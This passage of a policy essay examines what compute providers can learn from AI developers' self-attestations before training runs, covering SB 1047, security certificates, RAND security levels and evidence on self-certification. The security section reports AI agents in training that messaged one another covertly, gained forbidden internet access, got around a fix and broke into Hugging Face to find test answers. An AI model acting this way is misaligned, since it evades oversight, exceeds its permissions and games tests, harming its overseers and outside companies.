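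A developer can forecast closely how much computation a training run will use, and can forecast the model's prediction error quite well. For particular abilities, it should give a probability and explain which small runs or earlier models that probability is based on. It has no comparable basis for stating outright that the new model will be safe.

### The safety determination in SB 1047

California lawmakers once considered requiring something close to that flat statement. The April 2024 version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It also had to allow a safety margin and consider what others might add to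 the model after training.

Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to create weapons that cause mass casualties or to carry out cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that made the determination would have certified its reasons under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

The bill gave one explicit route to a positive determination. The new model had to do worse on all relevant benchmarks than a model already considered safe, and have no greater general ability. A company making a cheaper copy of an existing model might have qualified, but one training the most capable model yet would have had to rule out hazardous capabilities by some other argument.

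A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully, write a detailed safety protocol and meet several other conditions. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Making the determination exempted a developer from these duties, which gave developers a reason to be optimistic about a model that nobody could test yet.

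The penalty of perjury would have done little to correct this. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so it would not cover a developer that sincerely expected a harmless model. The bill also protected good-faith mistakes, as long as the developer reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other conditions. By then the model would exist, and someone could already have stolen it.

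Later drafts renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The legislature dropped both the exemption and the penalty of perjury before passing the bill. The version that Governor Newsom vetoed required an assessment of the model only before use or release, once the developer had something to test. SB 53 does not require a safety determination before training either.

### A specimen attestation

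The example below is for an imaginary developer that wants to train a model, N-4, on 32,000 H100 chips for about 90 days. A real attestation would also cover registration and security. The last column lists who is best placed to check each line, though some lines can be checked only after the run. Line 6 gives a probability, so one outcome could not refute it, but an assessor could score it together with the developer's other forecasts. The provider should treat lines that nobody can check yet as information about what the developer believes, not as grounds for releasing chips.

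| | Statement | Kind | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We published version 3 of our safety framework on February 1, 2027. It covers all ten subjects in California's SB 53 and applies to models in training." | Fact | Provider, by reading it |
| 2 | "Our chief risk officer has written authority to stop this run without asking the chief executive." | Fact | Outside assessor, from internal documents and interviews |
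| 3 | "We tested the released version of our last model, N-3, for biological, cyber and deception risks. The attached list includes every test we ran and every result." | Fact | Outside assessor, from test records |
| 4 | "Training N-4 will take between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP." | Forecast | Provider, from usage records |
| 5 | "Based on eight smaller runs, we are 90% confident that N-4's error on the attached sample of text will fall within the stated range." | Forecast | Outside assessor, by measuring the finished model |
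| 6 | "We estimate a 15% chance that N-4 will pass the cyberattack threshold in our framework." | Forecast | Outside assessor, over several runs |
| 7 | "N-4 will be no more deceptive in ordinary use than N-3." | Forecast | Nobody yet: small runs do not predict it, and models may recognize the tests |
| 8 | "We will test saved copies of N-4 at one-third and two-thirds of the planned computation, and the finished model before any internal use. The assessor will receive all results within seven days." | Promise | Outside assessor, from test records and dates |
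| 9 | "If any copy passes a threshold in our framework, we will stop training within 24 hours and tell the provider." | Promise | Outside assessor for the test result; provider for whether the chips stopped |
| 10 | "Our safeguards will be sufficient to prevent severe harm from N-4." | Forecast | Nobody yet: there is no agreed way to measure this before training |

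## Security certifications and what they leave out

A developer that tests its model as promised can still lose control of it if someone steals the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The thief can then run the model without the developer's safeguards. The risk begins before training ends, because developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a fault. A compute provider therefore has reason to ask how a developer protects its weights. Developers usually answer customers' security questions with certificates, and OpenAI and Anthropic hold several.

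### Four common certificates

| | Who issues it | What they examine | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An independent accounting firm | The design of security controls on one date (Type 1), or also their operation over a period (Type 2) | No expiry date, but companies usually get a new report each year |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body | How an organization manages information security | Three years, with annual audits |
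| ISO 42001 | A certification body | How an organization manages its development or use of AI | Three years, with annual audits |
| FedRAMP | The US government, after an outside assessment | A cloud service for federal agencies | Usually for as long as the service passes continuing reviews |

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion of a company's controls, not a certificate. Controls are safeguards and routines, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. A public example is *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR. METR's auditor assessed the design of its controls as of August 1, 2025, and signed the opinion on December 16. The auditor concluded that the controls would meet METR's security commitments if they operated effectively, but did not test whether they did.

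For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a stated period, which can be short. The software company Fragment's *2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* covers three months, while AWS's *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* announces reports covering 185 of Amazon's cloud services over a full year. The evidence also goes out of date. Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2024) reproduces a notice from the accountants' institute that a company may display the SOC logo for only 12 months after the date of its report.

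ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its own risks, chooses controls and reviews how well they work, and a certification body checks that it does so. Salesforce's *ISO 27001* offers each certificate alongside a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company has chosen. A compute provider needs both documents, because two companies with the same certificate may apply different controls.

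Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), issued to Microsoft for its Azure cloud, takes 21 pages to list the services and locations it covers, and says it should not be treated as a guarantee against breaches. A copy on the website of Osotspa, a Thai drinks company, expired on June 17, 2026. A provider that receives an old copy can check the certificate's current status in the public directory that Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* describes.

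ISO 42001 applies a similar approach to AI. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* describes Amazon's certificate as independent confirmation that the company is taking steps to manage the risks and opportunities of AI. Such a certificate is evidence of organized management, but little evidence of how hard it would be to steal a model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO 42001 entry dated October 21, 2025, but does not give the certification's scope. To learn the scope, a provider would need the certificate, which Anthropic makes available on its Trust Center.

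FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. It has Low, Moderate and High levels, based on how much harm a breach could cause. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists Low and Moderate, but not High, for the government versions of ChatGPT and of the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

### Checking whether the scope includes the weights

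OpenAI's list includes eight business products and two government products, but no research or training systems. Anthropic likewise lists its SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 credentials on a page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. Carahsoft's *TX-RAMP Level 2 Certification* (2026), about a Texas state certificate for Claude, says these products run in a "production environment" assessed under SOC 2 Type 2.

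A certificate for a production environment could cover the weights of released models, since they have to be loaded there to answer questions. But checkpoints from an unfinished run are on the training cluster and its storage, which may be outside the certificate's scope. Even in production, SOC 2 auditors work from the company's commitments, many of which concern customers' data. A developer may have promised to keep customers' prompts confidential without promising anything about its own weights.

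A provider could look for four things in the scope statement and the description of the system:

- training clusters, research networks and checkpoint storage;
- model weights, named as something the controls protect;
- the site where the run will take place;
- exclusions, such as the developer sandboxes and non-production accounts that METR's report leaves out.

If a certificate doesn't cover the training systems, it is still evidence of the company's general security habits, but not of how the company will protect the new model.

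*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) gives a timeline of a serious incident at OpenAI that occurred outside its products. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server and then gained internet access they were not supposed to have. OpenAI found and fixed the problem on July 4, but agents soon got around the fix. From July 9, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to June 30, which includes the first weeks of this activity. But the agents started from the research environment, so a report on ChatGPT and the API could be fully favorable without mentioning the activity.

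Extending the scope to the training cluster would solve only part of the problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that widely used standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, were not designed for data centers that train frontier models. The standards rely heavily on inspecting traffic that enters or leaves a data center, but most traffic during training passes between chips, often too fast for ordinary monitoring tools. They also lack adequate rules for checkpoints. The report still describes many of the existing controls as essential and recommends adding AI-specific requirements to them.

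Protecting only the weights would also leave a developer's research methods exposed. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, these methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee could reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

### RAND's five security levels

FedRAMP grades a service by the harm a breach could do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, instead grades security by the attacker a system could probably withstand. It defines five levels and lists suggested measures for each, some of which refer to existing standards.

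| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | An existing standard in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The lowest stage of a federal model for controlling network access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | A federal framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | NIST SP 800-171, federal requirements for contractors that hold sensitive information |
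| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

The standard in the last column is only one of many measures for each level, so meeting it does not establish the level. At SL3, for example, staff should also be able to use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team should try to break in. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The SL3 benchmark also anticipates the top level of the US Defense Department's contractor certification, which allows self-assessment at its lower levels.

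Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 appears in RAND's overview of the benchmarks. If a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit covered the model weights, it could support much of SL1 and parts of SL2, such as encryption, access control, staff training and incident response. It would be weak evidence for SL3, where the attacker may be an employee with legitimate access.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A certifier would have trouble writing a test for SL4 or SL5 while specialists disagree this much about what works. RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

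Leading developers do not appear to have published which RAND level their training systems meet. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, aimed mainly at attackers other than states. This resembles SL3, but Anthropic did not claim to have met RAND's benchmark. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels for models that reach certain capability thresholds, but does not report which level the company's current systems meet. OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention RAND levels where they list their certificates. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart gave only a personal estimate because the answer was "not publicly stated anywhere".

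As of December 2026, no organization appears to issue a certificate for SL3, SL4 or SL5. The most detailed attempt at a standard covers SL5, the top level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026, with help from security staff at AI companies. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

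Under the draft, computers with access to the weights would be on an isolated network, and each group of them would have to stay within one facility. Large transfers between facilities would use encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train a model across distant sites, according to the draft. The buildings would follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for secret material. But the organization's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the facility, so this part of the standard would be self-attested. The draft also treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific defenses against one to later versions.

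The US government is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft released in July, examines threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. The draft responds to a call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Neither draft creates a certificate that a provider could ask for.

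### Shared responsibility and the provider's own weaknesses

In a rented data center, the provider secures the buildings, hardware and network, and the customer secures its accounts, code and staff. The exact division depends on the contract. A developer that rents whole machines without the provider's software, for example, also has to secure the operating system. Heim and colleagues emphasize that neither side's work can replace the other's.

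METR's report shows how an audit can divide these duties. METR runs its platform on Amazon's cloud. The auditor assumed that Amazon's controls worked and did not examine them. METR reviews Amazon's audit reports at least once a year.

When a developer gives a compute provider a similar report, the auditor who wrote it will have assumed that the provider's own security is adequate. If that assumption is wrong, the weights may be exposed even if the developer's certificate is accurate. For instance, the developer could strictly limit which employees can open a checkpoint, but an intruder who got in through the provider's management network might bypass those limits.

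Recent tests suggest that this is a practical concern. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, mainly specialist AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds. They looked for weaknesses that were already public and found several kinds:

- At some providers, they could see information about other customers, including banks, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency.
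- At several providers, they broke out of the software boundary around their own job and took control of the system beneath it.
- At one provider, a combination of weaknesses let them run code in another customer's environment, which they demonstrated on a second account of their own.

Many of the problems came from outdated software or incorrect settings. In every case, the provider confirmed a fix in writing or SemiAnalysis verified it.

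According to the article's title, most neoclouds are bad at security, but the article describes individual cases and gives no overall failure rate. SemiAnalysis tested only providers that gave it a cluster, so the sample may not be typical. The firm also sells research on this industry. Still, successful break-ins are strong evidence about the providers involved, because the testers did not have to rely on anyone's description of the controls.

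Leading developers are less exposed to some of these weaknesses because, according to Nanos and colleagues, they rent whole machines and generally give the operator only read access to their systems. But they still depend on the provider's network and on specialized parts inside each machine. Some network cards, for example, contain a small computer whose software survives when the provider wipes the main machine for the next customer. The tests also produced different results in two environments run by the same provider, so a good result at one site is weak evidence about another.

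### Who should certify the provider

A provider that demands security evidence from developers should also have to supply evidence of its own security, and its assurances alone are not enough. The developer could test the provider, but it wants the run to start on time and can see only what a customer sees. SemiAnalysis had to interview providers about the parts of their systems that its tests could not reach.

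A better choice would be an outside firm with no financial stake in either company, which would examine the documents and also try to break in. The same firm could assess both the provider's and the developer's controls for the cluster that will host the run, including every control that one company assumes the other performs. If the two companies are audited separately, each auditor may leave the same control to the other.

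When the attackers are states, a private firm may not know enough about them. RAND expects reaching SL5 to require help from national security agencies, and these agencies could also help test it. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could require security measures by law, as the United States already does for data centers that handle health or defense data.

### Reading OpenAI's 2026 SOC 2 report

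Suppose a provider is due to start a 90-day training run for OpenAI on December 7, 2026, and asks for a security certificate. OpenAI could offer its latest SOC 2 Type 2 report. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists the period and subjects the report covers, and users who log in can read the full text.

| | What OpenAI publishes | What the provider should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of products, with no training systems | Does any control cover the new model's checkpoints? |
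| Subjects | Security, availability, confidentiality and privacy | Did the confidentiality tests include model weights, or only customers' data? |
| Period | July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 | What has changed since, especially after the July break-in at Hugging Face? |
| Exceptions | Nothing outside the full report | Which controls failed, and has OpenAI fixed them? |
| Expiry | No date | Will OpenAI have a newer report before the run ends? |

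The run would begin more than five months after the audited period ended and finish more than eight months after it. Companies often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. The letter is a self-attestation, even though it usually accompanies an auditor's report.

Exceptions are cases where the auditor found that a control did not work as described. An auditor can record several and still give a favorable overall opinion, so the provider has to read the test results too. Suppose the auditor checked 25 former employees and found that two still had working accounts. This would matter little if the two had worked in marketing, but a great deal if their accounts could open the model weights.

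The provider should also read the list of controls that the auditor assumed other companies were performing. Some of these may be the provider's own duties, such as guarding the building or isolating the network. The provider can check this part of the report most directly, by comparing those duties with what it does at the training site.

The most important gap is scope. OpenAI could not close it by December 7 with another Type 2 report, because the auditor would need to observe the controls over a period of time. An auditor could instead examine the design of the training cluster's controls when the provider hands over the cluster, as in a Type 1 report, and then test how they operate during the run. Fragment's three-month report suggests that 90 days is long enough for a Type 2 examination, but the provider would not receive the results until the model was finished.

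## Whether unverified self-certification changes behavior

An outside auditor signs a SOC 2 report, but only the developer would sign most of what it could tell a compute provider before a training run. The provider might want these signed statements because they are true often enough to be informative, even unchecked, or because having to sign them might make a developer more careful. Researchers have studied both possibilities in data protection, chemicals, air pollution and taxation. They mostly found inaccurate statements and little improvement where nobody checked, and better results where the signer expected a check or someone else held the same information.

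### How accurate unchecked statements are

Between 2000 and 2015, American companies could receive personal data from Europe under the US-EU Safe Harbor by declaring to the US Commerce Department that they followed seven privacy principles. The department then added them to a public list. No regulator examined the declarations, according to IAPP's *The Plain Truth About Safe Harbor*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, could act against a company that broke its published privacy promises.

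In *The US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2008) checked all 1,597 entries on the Safe Harbor list as of October 17, 2008. Removing duplicates, companies that handled no European data, and companies whose membership had lapsed left 1,109 members. He tested these only against the enforcement principle. Broadly, a company passed if its privacy policy was publicly available online, mentioned Safe Harbor, and named a working complaints body that an ordinary person could afford. Only 348 (31%) passed.

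Some of Connolly's criteria were strict. He failed 151 companies because people had to ask for the policy or log in to see it, and 107 because their complaints body charged high fees. Even if he had passed them all, the pass rate would have been about 55%. He did not test the other six principles.

Another 206 organizations claimed on their websites to be members when they were not. Many had evidently joined and then let their membership lapse, which can make a true claim false without anyone deciding to lie. More than half of the claims had been false for over a year, and the oldest had been false since June 2003.

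False claims of Safe Harbor membership persisted despite publicity and light enforcement. *EU/US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2013), notes for a European Parliament committee, reports 331 false claims in 2010 and 427 in September 2013. Because the scheme had also grown, the false share stayed at about one claim in seven. The European Commission estimated about 10%, according to IAPP. By then the FTC had brought six cases over false membership, all against small companies and without sanctions. Twelve more companies settled in early 2014 over lapsed certifications, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2014). The EU's highest court struck down the scheme in 2015, mainly because of US government surveillance.

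Some practices improved. About three-quarters of the listed companies had a privacy policy that Connolly could find in 2008, and by 2013 more than 90% of members did. Whether a policy existed was the easiest part of the scheme for outsiders to check. Cloud companies also did fairly well, and no major one was making a false membership claim in 2013. Connolly notes that they often have direct contracts with their clients, who may ask harder questions than website visitors. A frontier developer negotiating for 30,000 chips is in a similar position. But the false claimants also included household names with hundreds of millions of customers, so being well known was not enough to keep companies' claims accurate.

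An experiment on Danish taxpayers gives a better measure of how much outside information matters. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment, which used a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

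In the audits, evasion was much higher for income that only the taxpayer reported than for income that employers, banks and others reported directly to the tax authority. The 2010 working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives evasion rates of 37% for self-reported income and 0.3% for third-party-reported income. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, these figures imply an overall evasion rate of about 2%, with nearly nine-tenths of the evasion in self-reported income.

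In a Danish tax experiment, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that people who had been audited reported more of their own income the next year. Letters warning of a possible audit had the same effect, which was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), reports their conclusion that evasion is low in rich countries more because of reporting by third parties than because people are morally reluctant to cheat.

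Taxpayers are individuals, and a company may behave differently because several employees usually know the truth. The authority randomly assigned audits and letters but not types of income, so some of the gap between 0.3% and 37% may have other causes. Still, the distinction between income that someone else reports and income that only the taxpayer reports applies well to a training run. When a developer states how many FLOP it will use, it knows that the provider keeps usage records, much as an employee knows that the employer reports wages. No other company has records of whether the developer tested its last model for deception, so a statement about that testing is more like self-reported income.

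Defense contracting is the closest parallel, because the statements concern cybersecurity and the customer who receives them can withhold business. Since November 2020, the US Defense Department has required most contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to grade themselves against NIST SP 800-171, the standard that RAND cites for its third security level. Contractors start from a perfect score of 110 and subtract one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, down to a minimum of −203. The score goes into a government database. The department assigns these scores a confidence level of "low" because contractors produce them themselves.

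Some scores have been very wrong. According to the Justice Department, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the score was actually −142. The company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and it agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. The department also alleged that Georgia Tech had submitted a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that did not correspond to any system used for its defense work. The university's research corporation settled in September 2025 for $875,000. A provider could face the same problem if a developer accurately described its office network and let the provider assume that the description applied to the training cluster.

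These cases came to light because insiders reported them, so they do not show how common false scores are. But the Defense Department has decided not to rely on self-assessment for much of this work. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification began appearing in contracts in November 2025. Under the rules, a second phase starts on November 10, 2026, when contractors handling the more sensitive information generally need a certificate from an outside assessor. Self-assessment remains for the lowest level, and a senior official at every contractor must still affirm each year that the company complies.

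### Whether a promise improves conduct

An unchecked promise could do some good if it led a company to change its practices. The best evidence on this comes from Responsible Care, a program that the main American chemical trade association created in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every year, they assessed their own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive.

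The program resembled today's AI safety frameworks in several ways. Companies chose their own targets and how to meet them, and no outsider had to verify the results. The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

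The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting characteristics of each company. That calculation depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the program did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

Companies that join such a program may differ from those that don't. For example, a company might join because it was finding pollution hard to reduce, and its slow progress would then make the program look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Their method relied partly on conditions at a company's other plants. Political pressure over a plant in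 New Jersey might push a company to join but would not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant. If the Louisiana plant's emissions still change when the company faces such pressure at its other plants, the program is a likely cause.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase canceled roughly four years of progress. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, reported smaller increases in pollution per employee, and only in some calculations. The evidence that the program failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

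King and Lenox suggest that joining a respectable program could make a company behave worse, because campaigners and regulators may put less pressure on members, which lets them relax. A compute provider could create the same problem if its staff, or a regulator, treated signed statements as a reason to ask fewer questions.

The program may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, a developer may take a promise to protect its model weights more seriously than a promise to test for harms to others, because stolen weights would be a loss to the developer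 itself.

The association later tightened the program and made outside certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King then became more positive about the program. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste.

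Some companies keep unverified promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when they do so, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that committed to policing themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

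All three findings are discouraging for a provider that wants to rely on attestations. Government inspectors do not routinely visit AI developers as they visit factories. A developer that signs because it would otherwise get no chips is acting under an explicit threat. The developers that most need to improve would be the least likely to improve. The second finding is the least certain, because a company that volunteers without any threat may have been more conscientious to begin with.

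Having people sign a form before filling it in, rather than afterward, once seemed an easy way to make them more honest. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported a laboratory experiment with 101 people in which 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their results to earn more money, against 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In their second result, an insurance company's customers also appeared to report their mileage more honestly when they signed first.

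Neither result is reliable. In 2020, the same researchers and two colleagues repeated the laboratory experiment with 1,235 people and found that signing first did not reduce cheating. Five related experiments also showed no effect. In 2021, a post on Data Colada, a blog that examines research data, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance figures, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper that September. The blog later reported signs of tampering in the laboratory data as well. Moving the signature to the top of an attestation is therefore unlikely to make the answers more honest. These experiments did not test a signature that exposes a company to serious legal liability.

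### The record of AI companies

AI companies have made many public promises, and researchers have tried to establish how many they keep. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about safety, security and public trust. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring these commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company credit for an item only if the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

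The companies scored lowest on model-weight security, averaging 17%. The three items in this category were cybersecurity for the weights, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies got no credit for any of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got credit for two, and only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat program.

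These scores measure what outsiders could confirm, which may be much less than what the companies did. The companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and publishing too much detail could help a thief. Some companies that scored zero mainly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. The scores can also be too generous. Several companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether a company that met a commitment would have done the same without it.

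A provider that received only the public commitments would know as little about weight security as these researchers did. It could ask for more in private, but would have to specify what evidence it wanted. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend to governments that each commitment define its goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that companies report on their actions, for example six months later.

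Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) have since found, in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review, that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled during the year. They also note that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm.

Developers have a mixed record of following their own commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising to share results, while OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own standards. That decision was expensive and no outsider forced it, so a developer's internal rules can affect what it does, but the case does not show that signing an attestation before training would have changed anything.

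### The case for collecting signed statements anyway

A provider could still have good reasons to collect self-attestations. A named person has to take responsibility for each statement, and the developer becomes liable if one is false, which it would not be if it had said nothing. The provider gets a dated record of what the developer claimed before the run. Having to answer a question may also lead a developer to do work it had been putting off.

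The evidence that a named signatory helps is weak. Chief executives signed the Responsible Care assessments every year, but their companies did not improve faster than others. A signature may be more effective if it comes from someone, such as the head of security, who would know whether a statement was false and could refuse to sign. None of these studies tested that. The provider would also need to hear about any refusal, because otherwise the developer could find someone more willing to sign.

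The evidence that self-certification prompts companies to do the work is somewhat better. MORSECORP hired a consultant and learned that its security was far worse than it had reported. A developer asked to list every safety test of its last model might similarly discover that one was never run. But MORSECORP then waited 11 months to correct its score, so a company may find a problem while preparing a statement and still not disclose it. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to correct a statement within, say, seven days of learning that it is wrong, which would make waiting a separate breach.

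The dated record is the most useful part of a self-certification and takes almost no effort to produce. The government could build its case against MORSECORP because the company had entered a specific number on a known date. If the company had written only that it took security seriously, the government would have had no figure to compare with −142. But the record mainly helps after something has gone wrong, and it gives the provider little reason to believe the statement when the run starts.

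Liability depends heavily on which law applies. The defense cases rest on the False Claims Act, under which the US government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person who brings a successful case on the government's behalf usually receives 15% to 30% of the money. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. Such rewards make detection much more likely, because employees often know whether a certification is true and have a financial reason to report a false one.

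A false statement to a private compute provider would not normally fall under that act, since no government money is involved. The provider could sue for breach of contract or fraud, but it would have trouble showing a loss if the developer had paid its bills. The contract could require a large fixed payment for false statements, but American courts often refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the likely harm. A right to stop service is easier to enforce, because the provider does not have to prove its losses.

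State laws fill some of this gap. California's SB 53 already bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and bars large developers from making them about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act's penalties cover false or misleading statements connected with a developer's framework, and that only the state can bring a case. A provider that discovered a lie would therefore have to persuade the attorney general to act. Neither law clearly covers everything in an attestation. For example, a false forecast of how many chips a run will need may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

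### When a false statement pays

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty would need to be. A company that cares only about money gains from a false statement when:

gain from the statement > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer has rented the example cluster of 32,000 chips for about $1.5 million a day, and the provider will start the run only after the developer states that it has moved its checkpoint storage to an isolated network. The move will take another 30 days. If the developer waits until the statement is true, it will pay about $45 million for idle chips, which it could avoid by lying and starting today.

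New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about the cost of running the cluster for 16 hours. Even if the state were certain to detect the lie and impose the maximum, the developer would gain a net $44 million. If the chance of detection were 10%, the expected fine would be $100,000, the cost of less than two hours on the cluster.

The next table gives the penalty that would remove the gain for delays of different lengths.

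| Delay avoided by lying | Gain | Penalty needed if detection is certain | If detection is 50% likely | If detection is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| 7 days | $10.5 million | $10.5 million | $21 million | $105 million |
| 30 days | $45 million | $45 million | $90 million | $450 million |

The gain from lying could be smaller than this, because a developer with a long contract could use the chips for experiments or for serving users while it finished the security work, and would lose only part of their value. It could also be larger, because a month's lead over competitors may be worth more than a month's rent. The gain is close to zero when the requirement is easy to meet. A developer has little reason to lie about having published a safety framework, since it could publish one in less time than it would take to defend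 the lie. A provider can therefore accept a signature more readily for requirements that are easy to meet, and should look for other evidence when compliance would delay the run.

The calculation also leaves out several costs of being caught, the most direct of which is the loss of service. Suppose the provider would stop the run, and the developer would need 60 days to find another cluster and resume from a saved checkpoint. At $1.5 million per day of delay, as before, this would cost the developer $90 million. With the fine, the total penalty would be $91 million, and lying would stop being profitable once the chance of detection reached about 50%. Losing the chips would therefore cost the developer 90 times as much as the fine, but the threat deters lying only if the developer believes the provider would carry it out. A provider that depends on one customer for a third of its future revenue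 may struggle to convince that customer.

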